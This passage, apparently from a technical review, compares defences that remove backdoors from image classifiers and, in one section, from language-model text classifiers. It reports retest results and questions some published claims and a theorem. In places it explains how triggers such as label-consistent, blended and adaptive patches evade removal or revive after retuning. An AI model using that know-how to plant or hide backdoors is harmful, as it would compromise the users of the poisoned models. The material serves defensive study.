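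P also worked better than U when the trigger inversion was poor. When Xu and colleagues removed the feature mask but kept all five rounds, average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 11.0% for P and 36.1% for U. This may be because a purifier that regenerates the whole image disrupts some triggers by accident, as SemPurify does by design, while retraining mainly changes the model's responses to the triggers used in that retraining.

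None of these tests measured recovered accuracy. However, the model probably classified many triggered pictures correctly, because P and U both train on generated pictures with their true labels.

### What the defender needs

Both versions need the model's weights and gradients, so a customer who sees only the predictions of a rented classifier cannot use P, even though it works on the input. Both also need clean, labelled pictures. Xu and colleagues used 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, and report that 1% still gave promising results.

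The inversion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a desktop graphics card, less than a twentieth of the time that Unicorn needed. Its speed advantage grows with the number of classes because BTI-DBF doesn't search each one. The 60 seconds don't include the repair or the repeated rounds, and Chen and colleagues measured 15.49 minutes for P as a whole. That is still a modest amount of time, and it is spent only once. Afterwards, P has to run its purifier on each picture, while U has nothing extra to run.

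Xu and colleagues tried both versions on larger patches, on three other types of network and on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with similar success. On CIFAR-10, a chessboard pattern covering the whole picture had an ASR of 2.07% after P and 0% after U. They also trained a backdoored network so that its suspect features could classify clean pictures correctly, which should interfere with the mask. ASR was 5.32% after P and 0.78% after U.

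### The 2025 retest of P

Chen and colleagues got much worse results in *REFINE* when they ran the released code for P against seven attacks, again on ResNet-18. The table compares the remaining ASR in the two papers. The original ImageNet tests used 100 classes, and the retest used 50.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, retest | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
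| Patch | 1.23% | 5.60% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| Blend at 10% (noise in the original, cartoon in the retest) | 1.00% | 61.52% | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| Warp | 1.60% | 4.37% | 0.14% | 92.17% |
| Label-consistent patch | 1.11% | 88.92% | not tested | 73.81% |
| Patch trained to survive physical changes | not tested | 9.53% | not tested | 7.60% |
| Rotation of the whole picture | not tested | 4.80% | not tested | 6.94% |
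| Adaptive-Patch | not tested | 45.99% | not tested | 93.35% |

The retest confirms that P removes ordinary patches. P also unexpectedly worked against rotations, which BDMAE, ZIP and ShrinkPad had almost entirely failed to stop. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the rotation backdoor fell by only 2.6 points, so P wasn't simply ruining the images. When Chen and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, however, P failed on rotations, with an ASR of 98.73%.

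For blends, the obvious difference is the trigger. Xu and colleagues used random noise, and Chen and colleagues used Hello Kitty. The choice of network doesn't explain the gap, which also appeared when both teams tested VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. On those three, ASR after P was between 4.17% and 5.21% with noise, but 36.97%, 74.51% and 98.67% with Hello Kitty.

The warp results are harder to explain. Both teams used Nguyen and Tran's default settings and got similar results on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet one found an ASR of 0.14% and the other 92.17%. Chen and colleagues used a subset with different classes and half as many training pictures, and they trained their backdoored networks for 150 passes through the data instead of 300. If they also gave the defence 5% of the training pictures, P had 1,250 to learn from instead of 2,500. Any of these differences might have affected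 the ASR, but neither team varied them separately.

The label-consistent attack is perhaps the most informative case, because in the retest its patch was identical to the ordinary one. P cut ASR to 5.60% for the ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 but only to 88.92% for the label-consistent one. Since the purifier receives the same patch in both cases, the difference must come from the inversion, which depends on how the network learned the backdoor. In a label-consistent attack, the attacker poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, and first distorts them so that their normal features are harder to use. Adaptive-Patch also changes the network's internal features, by making triggered and clean pictures less distinct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF needs them to be distinct.

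### False triggers

Chen and colleagues blame the failures on pseudo-triggers, patterns that exploit a network's ordinary weaknesses, as adversarial perturbations do. Inversion searches for changes that have a large effect on the network, but it can't distinguish the effects of a backdoor from those of weaknesses that a clean network would also have.

BTI-DBF's generator formula has this problem too. The generator is trained to make a small change to the picture that moves the suspect features a long way, and an adversarial perturbation can do this. If the generator produces one, the rest of the procedure still runs normally. The purifier P learns to remove the perturbation, its training loss falls, and the generated pictures get their true labels again. But if the real trigger is a faint Hello Kitty, P has not been trained on anything like it. P has also learned to leave unfamiliar clean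 pictures unchanged, so it passes the cartoon through to the classifier.

The examples in *REFINE* fit this account. For a patch on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger resembled the real one, and P removed it. For the cartoon, the reconstruction looked very different from the real trigger, and the purified picture was still poor.

Clean accuracy shows little sign that training on false triggers also damaged useful content. With the cartoon backdoor, it fell from 91.04% to 87.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.15% to 65.44% on ImageNet, about as much as with backdoors that P did stop. P seems to have mostly preserved both the content and the trigger. The failure is hard to notice because clean accuracy and success against generated triggers, which the defender can measure, both look fine.

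Even a researcher who has the real trigger can't reliably judge a reconstruction by how close it is to the real one. Xu and colleagues compared the features of pictures carrying reconstructed triggers with those of pictures carrying real ones. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's average distance was much smaller for input-specific triggers (0.09) than for patches (8.20), even though it rarely found the right target class for the input-specific triggers and always did for the patches.

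A false trigger could also mislead U, which trains on the same generated pictures, but it might do less harm there. The patterns that InverTune reconstructed for blends and warps looked nothing like the originals, yet retraining with them still removed the backdoors. Retraining needs a pattern that affects the same parts of the network as the real trigger, whereas a purifier has to recognise the real trigger's pixels. However, U did worse than P when Xu and colleagues removed the feature mask. Chen and colleagues didn't test U, so their results don't show whether it would have removed the cartoon.

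### Retests of U

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested BTI-DBF as a model repair method while evaluating their own method in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. As in the original tests, they used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the clean training data. Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 99.64% to 16.83%. Clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.12%, almost twice the drop that Xu and colleagues had found.

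Most of that 16.83% comes from one attack. SIG's stripes, with correct labels on the poisoned pictures, still had an ASR of 83.26%. Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection, was at 20.60%. The other six were all below 10%, including patches (1.60%), warps (8.88%) and input-specific triggers (3.80%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that SIG and Refool mix the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, which would make them hard for a mask to separate. (Their text also says that BTI-DBF failed against an attack called Narcissus, with an ASR of 80.88%, but in their table that figure belongs to Neural Cleanse, and BTI-DBF's is 1.44%.)

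The same paper has two very different results for blended triggers. In the main comparison, BTI-DBF cut ASR from 100% to 5.60%, with clean accuracy at 83.57%. A later table has the same starting figures, but ASR after the defence is 82.60% and clean accuracy is 88.87%. If neither result is a misprint, BTI-DBF repaired what looks like the same network twice, removing most of the backdoor one time and leaving most of it intact the other. The failed repair also had higher clean accuracy, so a defender with only clean images would have preferred it.

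A low ASR after U doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues briefly retrained repaired models on data that included a few triggered pictures. Models repaired with BTI-DBF quickly relearned the backdoor, unlike those repaired with the attacker's real trigger. When Zhu and colleagues repeated this test with ten attacks, average ASR rose from 25.49% to 68.33% after BTI-DBF, and from 0.44% to 10.04% after repair with the real trigger.

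## Adversarial unlearning and what remains in the model afterwards

Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF retrain a model on a reconstruction of the attacker's trigger, so a bad reconstruction can make the repair fail. Adversarial unlearning doesn't need a reconstruction. The defender looks for the small change to clean images that most degrades the model's predictions, then trains the model to withstand it. A backdoor makes a model more vulnerable to such changes, so this training should weaken the backdoor even if the change looks nothing like the trigger.

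### One perturbation for every picture

The standard method is I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), which Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It solves a minimax problem, which Zhu and colleagues write in roughly this form:

min over θ, max over δ, of the average of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a clean picture, y is its true label and L is the classification loss. The perturbation δ has a size limit and is the same for every picture. The inner step searches for the δ that raises the average loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The defender also trains on unperturbed pictures to preserve accuracy on clean pictures.

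Suppose the defender has three clean stop signs and two candidate perturbations. With A, the losses on the three signs are 6, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of about 2.1. With B, the loss is 3 on each sign. I-BAU picks B because its average loss is higher, even though A does more damage to the first sign. A sticker that works on every sign acts like B, whereas almost any network has weaknesses like A that affect a single picture.

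Changing the weights may change which perturbation is worst. I-BAU accounts for this with an implicit gradient, which includes the effect of a weight change on the perturbation that the inner step finds. The defender needs white-box access and some clean, labelled images but doesn't have to know the target class, because any misclassification raises the loss.

### I-BAU on small and large pictures

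Xu and colleagues included I-BAU in their comparison with BTI-DBF. On CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of at most 9.63% across six attacks and cost about three points of clean accuracy. On German traffic signs, ASR was never above 0.05%. The results on 100 ImageNet classes were very different:

| Trigger on ImageNet | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 73.23% → 71.59% | 99.98% → 98.91% |
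| Blended noise | 72.38% → 53.47% | 99.99% → 98.41% |
| Warp | 74.44% → 72.87% | 99.85% → 95.94% |
| Input-specific | 73.76% → 54.61% | 99.76% → 15.22% |
| Reduced colours | 63.33% → 58.92% | 99.83% → 96.09% |

Clean accuracy hardly moved with the patch and the warp, so the retraining probably changed little of importance in the model. Clean accuracy fell by 19 points with blended noise, yet the backdoor still worked almost every time. In that case, I-BAU may have trained the model against one of the many other weaknesses of a network with large inputs and 100 classes.

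Yang, Xu and colleagues got a much better result for patches on ImageNet. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, I-BAU cut the ASR of a patch to 0.73%. They used a different network, ResNet-34, and a smaller amount of clean data. Their task may also have been easier, because all their ImageNet percentages fit a test set of 1,200 pictures with 100 in the target class, which suggests about 12 classes instead of 100. I-BAU still left an ASR of 90.36% for a blended trigger, and its average ASR over seven attacks was 30.71%.

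The results on CIFAR-10 also vary between teams, all of which were testing I-BAU as a competitor to their own method. These are the attack success rates after I-BAU:

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.33% | 1.50% | 4.37% |
| Blend | 0.56% | 46.40% | 17.23% |
| Warp | 2.88% | 2.80% | 0.96% |
| Input-specific | 9.63% | 4.30% | 25.01% |
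| Label-consistent patch | 1.60% | not tested | 31.23% |
| Stripes (SIG) | not tested | 93.62% | 38.66% |
| Narcissus | not tested | 99.68% | not tested |

The teams agree about patches and warps. I-BAU does well against warps, even though a warp isn't a fixed perturbation, because the defence only has to change the weights that the backdoor uses. The worst results are for SIG and Narcissus, which leave the labels of the poisoned pictures correct. Narcissus poisons just 0.05% of the training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to the mixing of backdoor and ordinary features, which they also suspect is why BTI-DBF fails against SIG.

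### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

Zhu and colleagues (2026) think that existing methods fail because they correct the model's answers without considering how the model stores the backdoor. They draw on continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Earlier work found that the loss is greater when the tasks are similar. Here, the defender wants to cause this kind of forgetting so that the model loses the backdoor.

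The analysis treats the model's history as three tasks in order: classifying clean pictures, learning the backdoor and unlearning it. A poisoned network really learns the first two together, and usually picks up the backdoor faster. Zhu and colleagues justify the reordering by arguing that the two tasks mostly use different directions in the space of weights. They also approximate the network as linear in its weights, so that a change in the weights alters the output by

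∇f(x) · (θ_new − θ_old)

Unlearning is complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered pictures. In the linear approximation, this happens when unlearning reverses the weight change that the backdoor caused:

θ_unlearned − θ_backdoored = −(θ_backdoored − θ_clean)

Suppose a network has two weights. The first determines its answers on clean pictures, and the second determines how strongly the trigger pulls towards the target class. Clean training sets the weights to (4, 0), and the backdoor moves them to (4, 3). Complete unlearning would move them by (0, −3), back to (4, 0). Training against a weakness unrelated to the backdoor might instead move them by (−1, −1), to (3, 2). A pull of 2 may be too weak to change the label, in which case the attack success rate (ASR) would be low even though most of the backdoor remains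 and a little retraining could revive it.

### BI-BAU's remedy and results

To reverse the backdoor's weight change, the defender needs training pictures that a clean model would label correctly but the backdoored model would assign to the target class. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning) uses the model being repaired instead. This model is a poor substitute at first because it starts out backdoored, but it should improve as the repair goes on.

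BI-BAU alternates between two steps. It first searches for perturbed pictures that fool the original backdoored model but that the model under repair still classifies correctly. An extra term favours perturbations that move a picture's features in the direction in which the two models' final layers differ. BI-BAU then trains the model under repair on these pictures with their true labels, penalising changes to weights the model relies on for clean pictures and rewarding changes to weights it relies on for the perturbed ones.

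On CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, the version that doesn't know the target class cut average ASR from 99.64% to 1.41%, compared with 33.77% for I-BAU and 9.96% for SAU, another adversarial unlearning method. Average clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. The drop was larger when removing SIG's stripes, from 88.81% to 78.29%.

The more important test is whether the backdoor comes back. Zhu and colleagues checked this using retuning, Min and colleagues' brief retraining test, with one to five triggered pictures. The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, and PAM is a repair that Min and colleagues designed to survive retuning.

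| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

BI-BAU comes close to unlearning with the real trigger, which defenders don't ordinarily have. An experiment with parts of the method removed supports the diagnosis. On four attacks, plain adversarial training left an ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retuning. Adding the terms that aim the training at the backdoor lowered the ASR to 3.00% before retuning and 6.82% after, but clean accuracy fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Adding the terms that protect clean accuracy raised it to 84.16%.

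BI-BAU takes little extra time. On CIFAR-10, it needed 418 seconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 308 seconds for the same number of passes of standard training. It works less well when the attacker makes triggered pictures resemble the target class inside the network. Zhu and colleagues built two such attacks, and BI-BAU cut their average ASR to 5.95% but lowered clean accuracy by 17.61 points. They acknowledge that an attacker who takes this approach further might get past the defence.

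### Pushing one class away from the others

Logit-margin repulsion, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no perturbations. It first trains the model to misclassify a small batch of clean images until accuracy is close to chance. This weakens the features of ordinary classes and leaves the backdoor largely intact, so the class with the highest average log-probability afterwards is probably the backdoor's target. The researchers report that this identified the right class in every test.

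The next step works on logits, the raw class scores. For every clean picture that doesn't belong to the suspected class c, the method adds a penalty of

max(0, z_c − z_best + 3)

where z_c is the score for class c and z_best is the highest score among the others. Suppose a stop sign has a score of 6 for "stop", 4.5 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", and the trigger adds 2 to the "speed limit" score. With the trigger, "speed limit" gets 6.5 and wins. The penalty on the clean sign is 4.5 − 6 + 3 = 1.5, and training can remove it by lowering the "speed limit" score to 3. The same trigger now brings that score to only 5, and the sign stays a stop sign.

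A trigger that added 10 would still succeed, and the penalty does not limit how much the trigger can add. The method therefore depends on the retraining and a pruning step to weaken the trigger as well. The pruning removes the final-layer features whose weights for class c changed most during the retraining. A short round of ordinary training then restores accuracy on class c, which the method has ignored until then.

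With clean data equal to 1% of the test set, this cut average ASR on CIFAR-10 over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point. On ImageNet, ASR fell from 94.18% to 0.68%. SIG's stripes, which I-BAU and BTI-DBF handled badly in other tests, had an ASR of 0.17% on CIFAR-10. In a plotted example, the repaired network misclassified 387 triggered pictures and 386 clean ones, so it apparently assigned the triggered pictures their true labels again.

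The method also works on conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until the customer compresses the model. The trigger does nothing in the uncompressed model, so a search for it is likely to find nothing. After logit-margin repulsion, the attack success rates were 0.47% and 0.14% for two backdoors that activate when the weights are rounded to 8 bits. All these results come from the developers, who didn't use the retuning test.

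### Choosing a repair by the shape of the mask

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) reconstruct a trigger, but they use the reconstruction partly to decide whether to rely on it. Their method adds low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a layer that leave its original weights W unchanged. The layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W.

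To find the target class, the defence trains an adapter towards each class in turn. Because a backdoor already makes its target class easy to reach, the adapter for that class should need only a small change that is well aligned with W. The defence therefore selects the class whose adapter has the best combination of small size and high alignment. It picked the right class in 86.7% of models, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse in the same tests.

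The method then reconstructs a mask and pattern for the suspected class, much as Neural Cleanse does. If the mask is compact, the defender unlearns the pattern in the usual way but trains only an adapter. If the mask is large and diffuse, Arazzi and Nocera take this as a sign that the trigger covers the whole picture and that the reconstruction has failed, so the defender briefly fine-tunes the model on clean pictures instead. The idea is that a whole-image trigger overlaps with features also found in clean pictures, so ordinary training will disturb it. The method used the adapter in about 71% of cases.

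Clean retraining did almost nothing against the white-square triggers in the Neural Cleanse tests, so reserving it for diffuse masks makes sense, but the results are mixed. For warps, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 31.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86% to 18.4% on traffic signs. Patches should suit the adapter repair, but a compact mask evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work, since their ASR was still 26.8% on CIFAR-10 and 46.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

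Across all models where the method found the right target, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 19.9%, with a median of 9.7%, and clean accuracy was 78.2%. I-BAU had a lower ASR of 8.3% in this comparison, but its clean accuracy was only 54.6%. The adapter's main advantage is that it changes only 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, while repairing the full model changes at least 8 million.

In the main tests, attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, a large share. When they poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, the method's list of suspected classes included the target class 42% of the time.

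### Other patterns that reach the target class

All these repairs are judged by whether the attacker's trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong test, because training on poisoned data creates a region in the model's internal features that many different patterns can reach, and unlearning one trigger stops only that pattern from reaching it.

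The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks: a white square, a blended Hello Kitty image, a warp and an input-specific trigger. After repairing each network, they measured the ASR of the original trigger and the share of pictures for which they could find a different pattern that made the network predict the target class. They searched for a separate pattern for each picture, with full access to the repaired model.

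The table shows results for two repair methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate the internal attention of a clean teacher network.

| Original backdoor | After BAN: original trigger; other patterns | After NAD: original trigger; other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73%; 80.88% | 8.92%; 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44%; 87.48% | 7.86%; 79.11% |
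| Warp | 8.58%; 81.96% | 10.37%; 68.06% |
| Input-specific | 21.13%; 74.22% | 10.43%; 85.02% |

With ten classes, a 10% success rate is about chance, so by the usual measure both repairs had nearly always worked. Abad and colleagues also retrained models on the real trigger with true labels, which is the ideal version of unlearning. The original trigger's success rate again fell close to chance, except when the trigger was input-specific, but other patterns often remained highly effective.

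Retraining on the other patterns didn't help either. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the researchers collected these patterns, trained the model to ignore them and then searched for new ones. The new patterns still worked on more than 95% of pictures for the patch, blend and warp backdoors.

### The missing comparison with a clean model

These rates of 63% to 87% would be alarming if clean models gave much lower ones, but there is no baseline to compare them with. Abad and colleagues tried the original triggers on clean models and found success rates near chance, but they didn't search those models for other patterns. It is easy to push almost any image classifier into a chosen class with a small change tailored to one picture, even if nobody has tampered with the model. That ordinary weakness could account for much or even all of the measured success.

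Abad and colleagues' own results make this a serious possibility. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, a standard adversarial attack that used no information about the backdoor except its target class succeeded on 97% to 99% of pictures for three of the four backdoors. They take this as a sign that alternative triggers are common, but you would also expect it if the target class were no easier to reach than any other. Aiming the same attack at a class the backdoor did not target would have helped to separate these explanations, even without a clean model.

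Abad and colleagues concede that a high success rate doesn't prove that a pattern uses the backdoor, so they estimate the direction in which the real trigger moves a picture's features and favour patterns that move them the same way. On an unrepaired model with a patch backdoor, moving clean features along this direction raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to almost 100%.

However, the paper defines the backdoor region as all the features that the final layer assigns to the target class. If that class is "aeroplane", the region also contains the features of every correctly classified aeroplane image. It also contains the features of a frog image altered by a pattern that makes the network classify it as an aeroplane, even if the pattern doesn't use the backdoor.

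The retuning tests provide better evidence that something remains, because they have controls. Zhu and colleagues report that retuning revived many backdoors after SAU and ANP, whereas clean models strongly resisted it. Models repaired with the real trigger also resisted it in most cases. Their average was 10.04%, nearly all of it from two attacks, Refool (70.80%) and ISSBA (26.10%), and none of the other eight exceeded 2.60%.

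A related test comes even closer to the comparison that Abad and colleagues left out. It searches for perturbations that revive the backdoor in a repaired model, with settings meant to avoid perturbations that also work on clean models. The average success rate was 56.19% after BTI-DBF and 45.74% after SAU, but only 1.47% after unlearning with the real trigger. This suggests that imperfect repairs leave much of the backdoor behind, and that many of the patterns Abad and colleagues found after ideal unlearning were ordinary weaknesses.

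The two teams used different networks and training methods, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single pattern that works across many pictures and models, and they leave that search to future work. A shared pattern would be stronger evidence because ordinary weaknesses usually differ from picture to picture, which is also why I-BAU looks for a shared perturbation.

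A defender can't easily run either of the better tests, because both need pictures with the attacker's real trigger.

### Training over a range of triggers

A defender could respond by training the model against many triggers at once. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) does this for text classifiers, where a trigger may be a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. Its method, TICU, inserts triggers into clean texts and trains the model to respond as if they weren't there.

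They designed it partly to avoid a fault in gradient ascent, a cruder form of unlearning that raises the model's loss on poisoned examples. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label a business story "World", with probabilities of 0.90 for World, 0.06 for Sports, 0.03 for Business and 0.01 for Science. Gradient ascent lowers the score for World and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so Sports gains twice as much as Business. The trigger may end up making the model label business stories "Sports", in which case ASR would be zero even though the trigger still controls the answer.

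TICU minimises

L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · ‖θ − θ_backdoored‖²

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean texts. L_pred measures how much the trigger changes the predicted probabilities, and L_rep measures how much it changes the model's internal representation. The last term keeps the weights close to their starting values. The method measures the change in probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence for a text is at most ε, inserting the trigger can change the probability of any class by at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02, that is ten percentage points.

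Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models, three datasets and three attacks. Their main measure compares accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data, so it also detects a trigger that has only moved to another class. TICU was best in 30 of the 45 combinations. On film reviews with a phrase as the trigger, TICU brought Qwen2 within 0.27 points of the retrained model, compared with 2.62 for the best competitor. TICU's advantage was larger for LLaMA-2, at 0.36 points against 12.10, but this result is less certain because the competitor's standard deviation over three runs was 14.02.

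TICU did badly in some cases. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure in news stories, the repaired Mistral model classified 46.80% of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model, and the best competitor did no better than TICU. Removing the penalty on weight changes made TICU much worse. For Qwen2 on news stories with a rare-word trigger, the share of texts flipped to the attacker's class rose from 9.33% to 40.93%.

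The range of triggers is also limited, because TICU estimates it from poisoned examples that a separate detector has found in the training data. A customer with only a finished model doesn't have that data. If the detector misses a trigger, the training may not cover it. Chapagain and colleagues state that the bound holds only for the triggers used in training. They didn't test image models or search the repaired models for the kind of alternative patterns that Abad and colleagues describe.

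## REFINE and InstantForget: changing the computation without changing the weights

Besides cleaning the picture or retraining the network, a defence can change the computation while leaving the weights alone. REFINE (Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns each picture into something unrecognisable and changes which class each of the network's outputs stands for. InstantForget (June 2026) leaves the picture unaltered and edits the network's features just before the final layer.

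### New meanings for the network's outputs

REFINE borrows from model reprogramming, which adapts a frozen network to a task it wasn't trained to do. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes the usual method: the user shrinks the new image, surrounds it with a frame of trainable noise, runs the frozen network and maps its outputs to labels for the new task. REFINE uses the same approach to make a network do its original task again.

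A frame leaves the trigger in the picture, so REFINE uses a U-Net instead of a frame. BTI-DBF also uses this kind of network to redraw pictures. When Chen and colleagues tried an ordinary frame on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from about 91% to 75%, and warping triggers still had an ASR of 25.76%.

The defender draws up a random table M that gives every output a new meaning, with no output keeping its old one. In one of the paper's examples, the output "ship" means "aeroplane", and "aeroplane" means "cat". The defender then freezes the backdoored network F and trains the U-Net T so that the translated answer M(F(T(x))) matches the label F gave to the original picture x. This requires clean pictures but no labels. A second loss term makes transformed pictures of the same class more alike and those of different classes less alike.

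With this table, the U-Net has to turn every picture of an aeroplane into one the network classifies as a ship. The transformed pictures don't look like ships or anything else a person could recognise, though those from the same class resemble one another.

Without the shuffle, the U-Net could match every label by returning the picture unchanged, trigger included, because the labels are the network's own outputs for the original pictures. The shuffle makes that solution wrong for every class. An aeroplane's original features still lead to the output "aeroplane", but that output now means "cat". The U-Net therefore has to build new features for every class, and the training doesn't reward it for keeping a small yellow square in the corner.

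### Less than 3% on seven attacks

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on the same seven backdoors they used to test BDMAE and BTI-DBF. ASR was at most 1.73% on CIFAR-10 and 2.71% on 50 ImageNet classes, even for the blended cartoon and the rotation. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it rose for only three of the seven backdoors and fell by 4.5 points for the patch trained to survive physical changes, although the paper reports that it improved.

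The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results without the shuffle. The three clean accuracy figures are for no defence, REFINE without the shuffle and the full REFINE.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR without the shuffle | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.70%; 91.23%; 90.92% | 70.76% | 0.68% |
| Cartoon blended at 10% | 91.10%; 90.59%; 90.65% | 75.30% | 0.51% |
| Warp | 91.09%; 91.03%; 90.45% | 99.53% | 0.88% |
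| Patch trained to survive physical changes | 93.59%; 92.86%; 90.92% | 1.60% | 1.36% |
| Rotation of the whole picture | 92.43%; 91.67%; 90.89% | 72.46% | 1.97% |
| Label-consistent patch | 92.30%; 91.88%; 90.57% | 69.15% | 1.25% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.54%; 89.77%; 90.17% | 62.94% | 0.27% |

For warps without the shuffle, clean accuracy was within 0.06 points of the undefended network's and the backdoor worked almost every time, as you would expect from a U-Net that changes almost nothing.

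However, ASR is a poor measure of REFINE. Suppose the attacker's target is "aeroplane" and the U-Net leaves a warp trigger fully effective. The network outputs "aeroplane", which REFINE relabels as "cat". ASR is then zero, even though the backdoor worked every time. The same would happen with any target, because REFINE changes the meaning of every output. The relabelling alone could therefore explain the fall in ASR from 99.53% to 0.88%.

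Chen and colleagues don't report recovered accuracy, which would show whether the network classifies triggered pictures correctly after REFINE. For a patch, their plots show the features of triggered and clean pictures of one class mixed together after the transformation, which suggests that the network recognises the triggered ones again. REFINE's drastic transformation probably breaks many whole-image triggers too, but the published figures don't establish this. Even if the network doesn't recover the correct class, an attacker who wanted one particular answer has failed.

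The random table also makes it hard for an attacker to prepare for REFINE. With ten classes there are 1,334,961 possible tables, and the defender picks one after the attacker has finished. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the backdoored network with a U-Net and their own table, and ASR after REFINE was still about 1%. The extra training also cut the network's clean accuracy from 91.74% to 84.53%, which a customer might notice.

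### A lot of clean pictures, and a simpler use for them

The defender needs many unlabelled pictures from the same distribution as the training data. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, REFINE lowered clean accuracy from 92.31% to 91.20%. Clean accuracy was 87.81% with 40% of the pictures and 83.93% with 20%. In a separate test with 10%, it was only 78% to 80%, although ASR stayed below 3%. BTI-DBF used 5%, but those pictures had to be labelled.

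Images from another dataset can partly substitute for the original ones. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that defence data whose content differs greatly from the original can lower clean accuracy and make ASR unstable. REFINE still worked under a milder shift. When Chen and colleagues trained the U-Net on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different distribution, clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 88.39%, and ASR was 1.40%.

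Training the U-Net also requires gradients, which a rented classifier doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to copy the rented classifier's class probabilities on clean pictures. They fitted the U-Net to the substitute, then used the U-Net with the rented classifier. ASR on the rented classifier was below 4% for all seven attacks, with clean accuracy between 87.44% and 89.84%.

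The substitute did better by itself. For six of the seven attacks, it had an ASR between 1.11% and 4.30% before REFINE was applied, and its clean accuracy was between 90.36% and 92.76%. A defender with this many pictures could keep the substitute and discard the original. The exception was the warp attack, where the substitute inherited the backdoor and had an ASR of 99.84%, which the paper doesn't explain.

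REFINE at least takes little compute. Training took 37 minutes on a desktop graphics card, and the defended network then classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 6.31 seconds.

### The theorem behind the shuffle

Chen and colleagues support the shuffle with a theorem. It limits the average change in the network's predictions to a multiple of the distance between its features before and after processing:

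E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

F(x) lists the probabilities the network gives the K classes for picture x, and x̃ is the processed picture. μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the features of all pictures before and after processing. W₁, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the smallest average distance the features in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The factor α reflects how strongly the processed picture depends on the original.

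The theorem is false as stated, because W₁ compares the two collections of features as wholes, regardless of which picture each feature came from. Suppose there are only two pictures, a cat and a dog, equally common, and the processing turns each into the other. The collection of features is the same before and after, so W₁ is 0. The theorem then implies that no prediction changes, but both do. The error in the proof is treating the classes whose probabilities rise and fall most as fixed, when they differ from picture to picture.

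A simpler bound does hold, and it is enough for the argument:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖

Here f(x) is the list of raw class scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax never increases the distance between two lists, so the average change in a picture's probabilities can't exceed the average change in its scores.

Chen and colleagues conclude from their theorem that ordinary pre-processing faces a trade-off. It has to keep the features close to where they were for the network to stay accurate, but this also preserves the attacker's answer. The bound supports this for triggered pictures. Suppose the network gives a stickered stop sign probabilities of 0.01 for "stop", 0.98 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", and the defender wants 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The probabilities have to move a distance of 1.29, so the scores must move at least that far.

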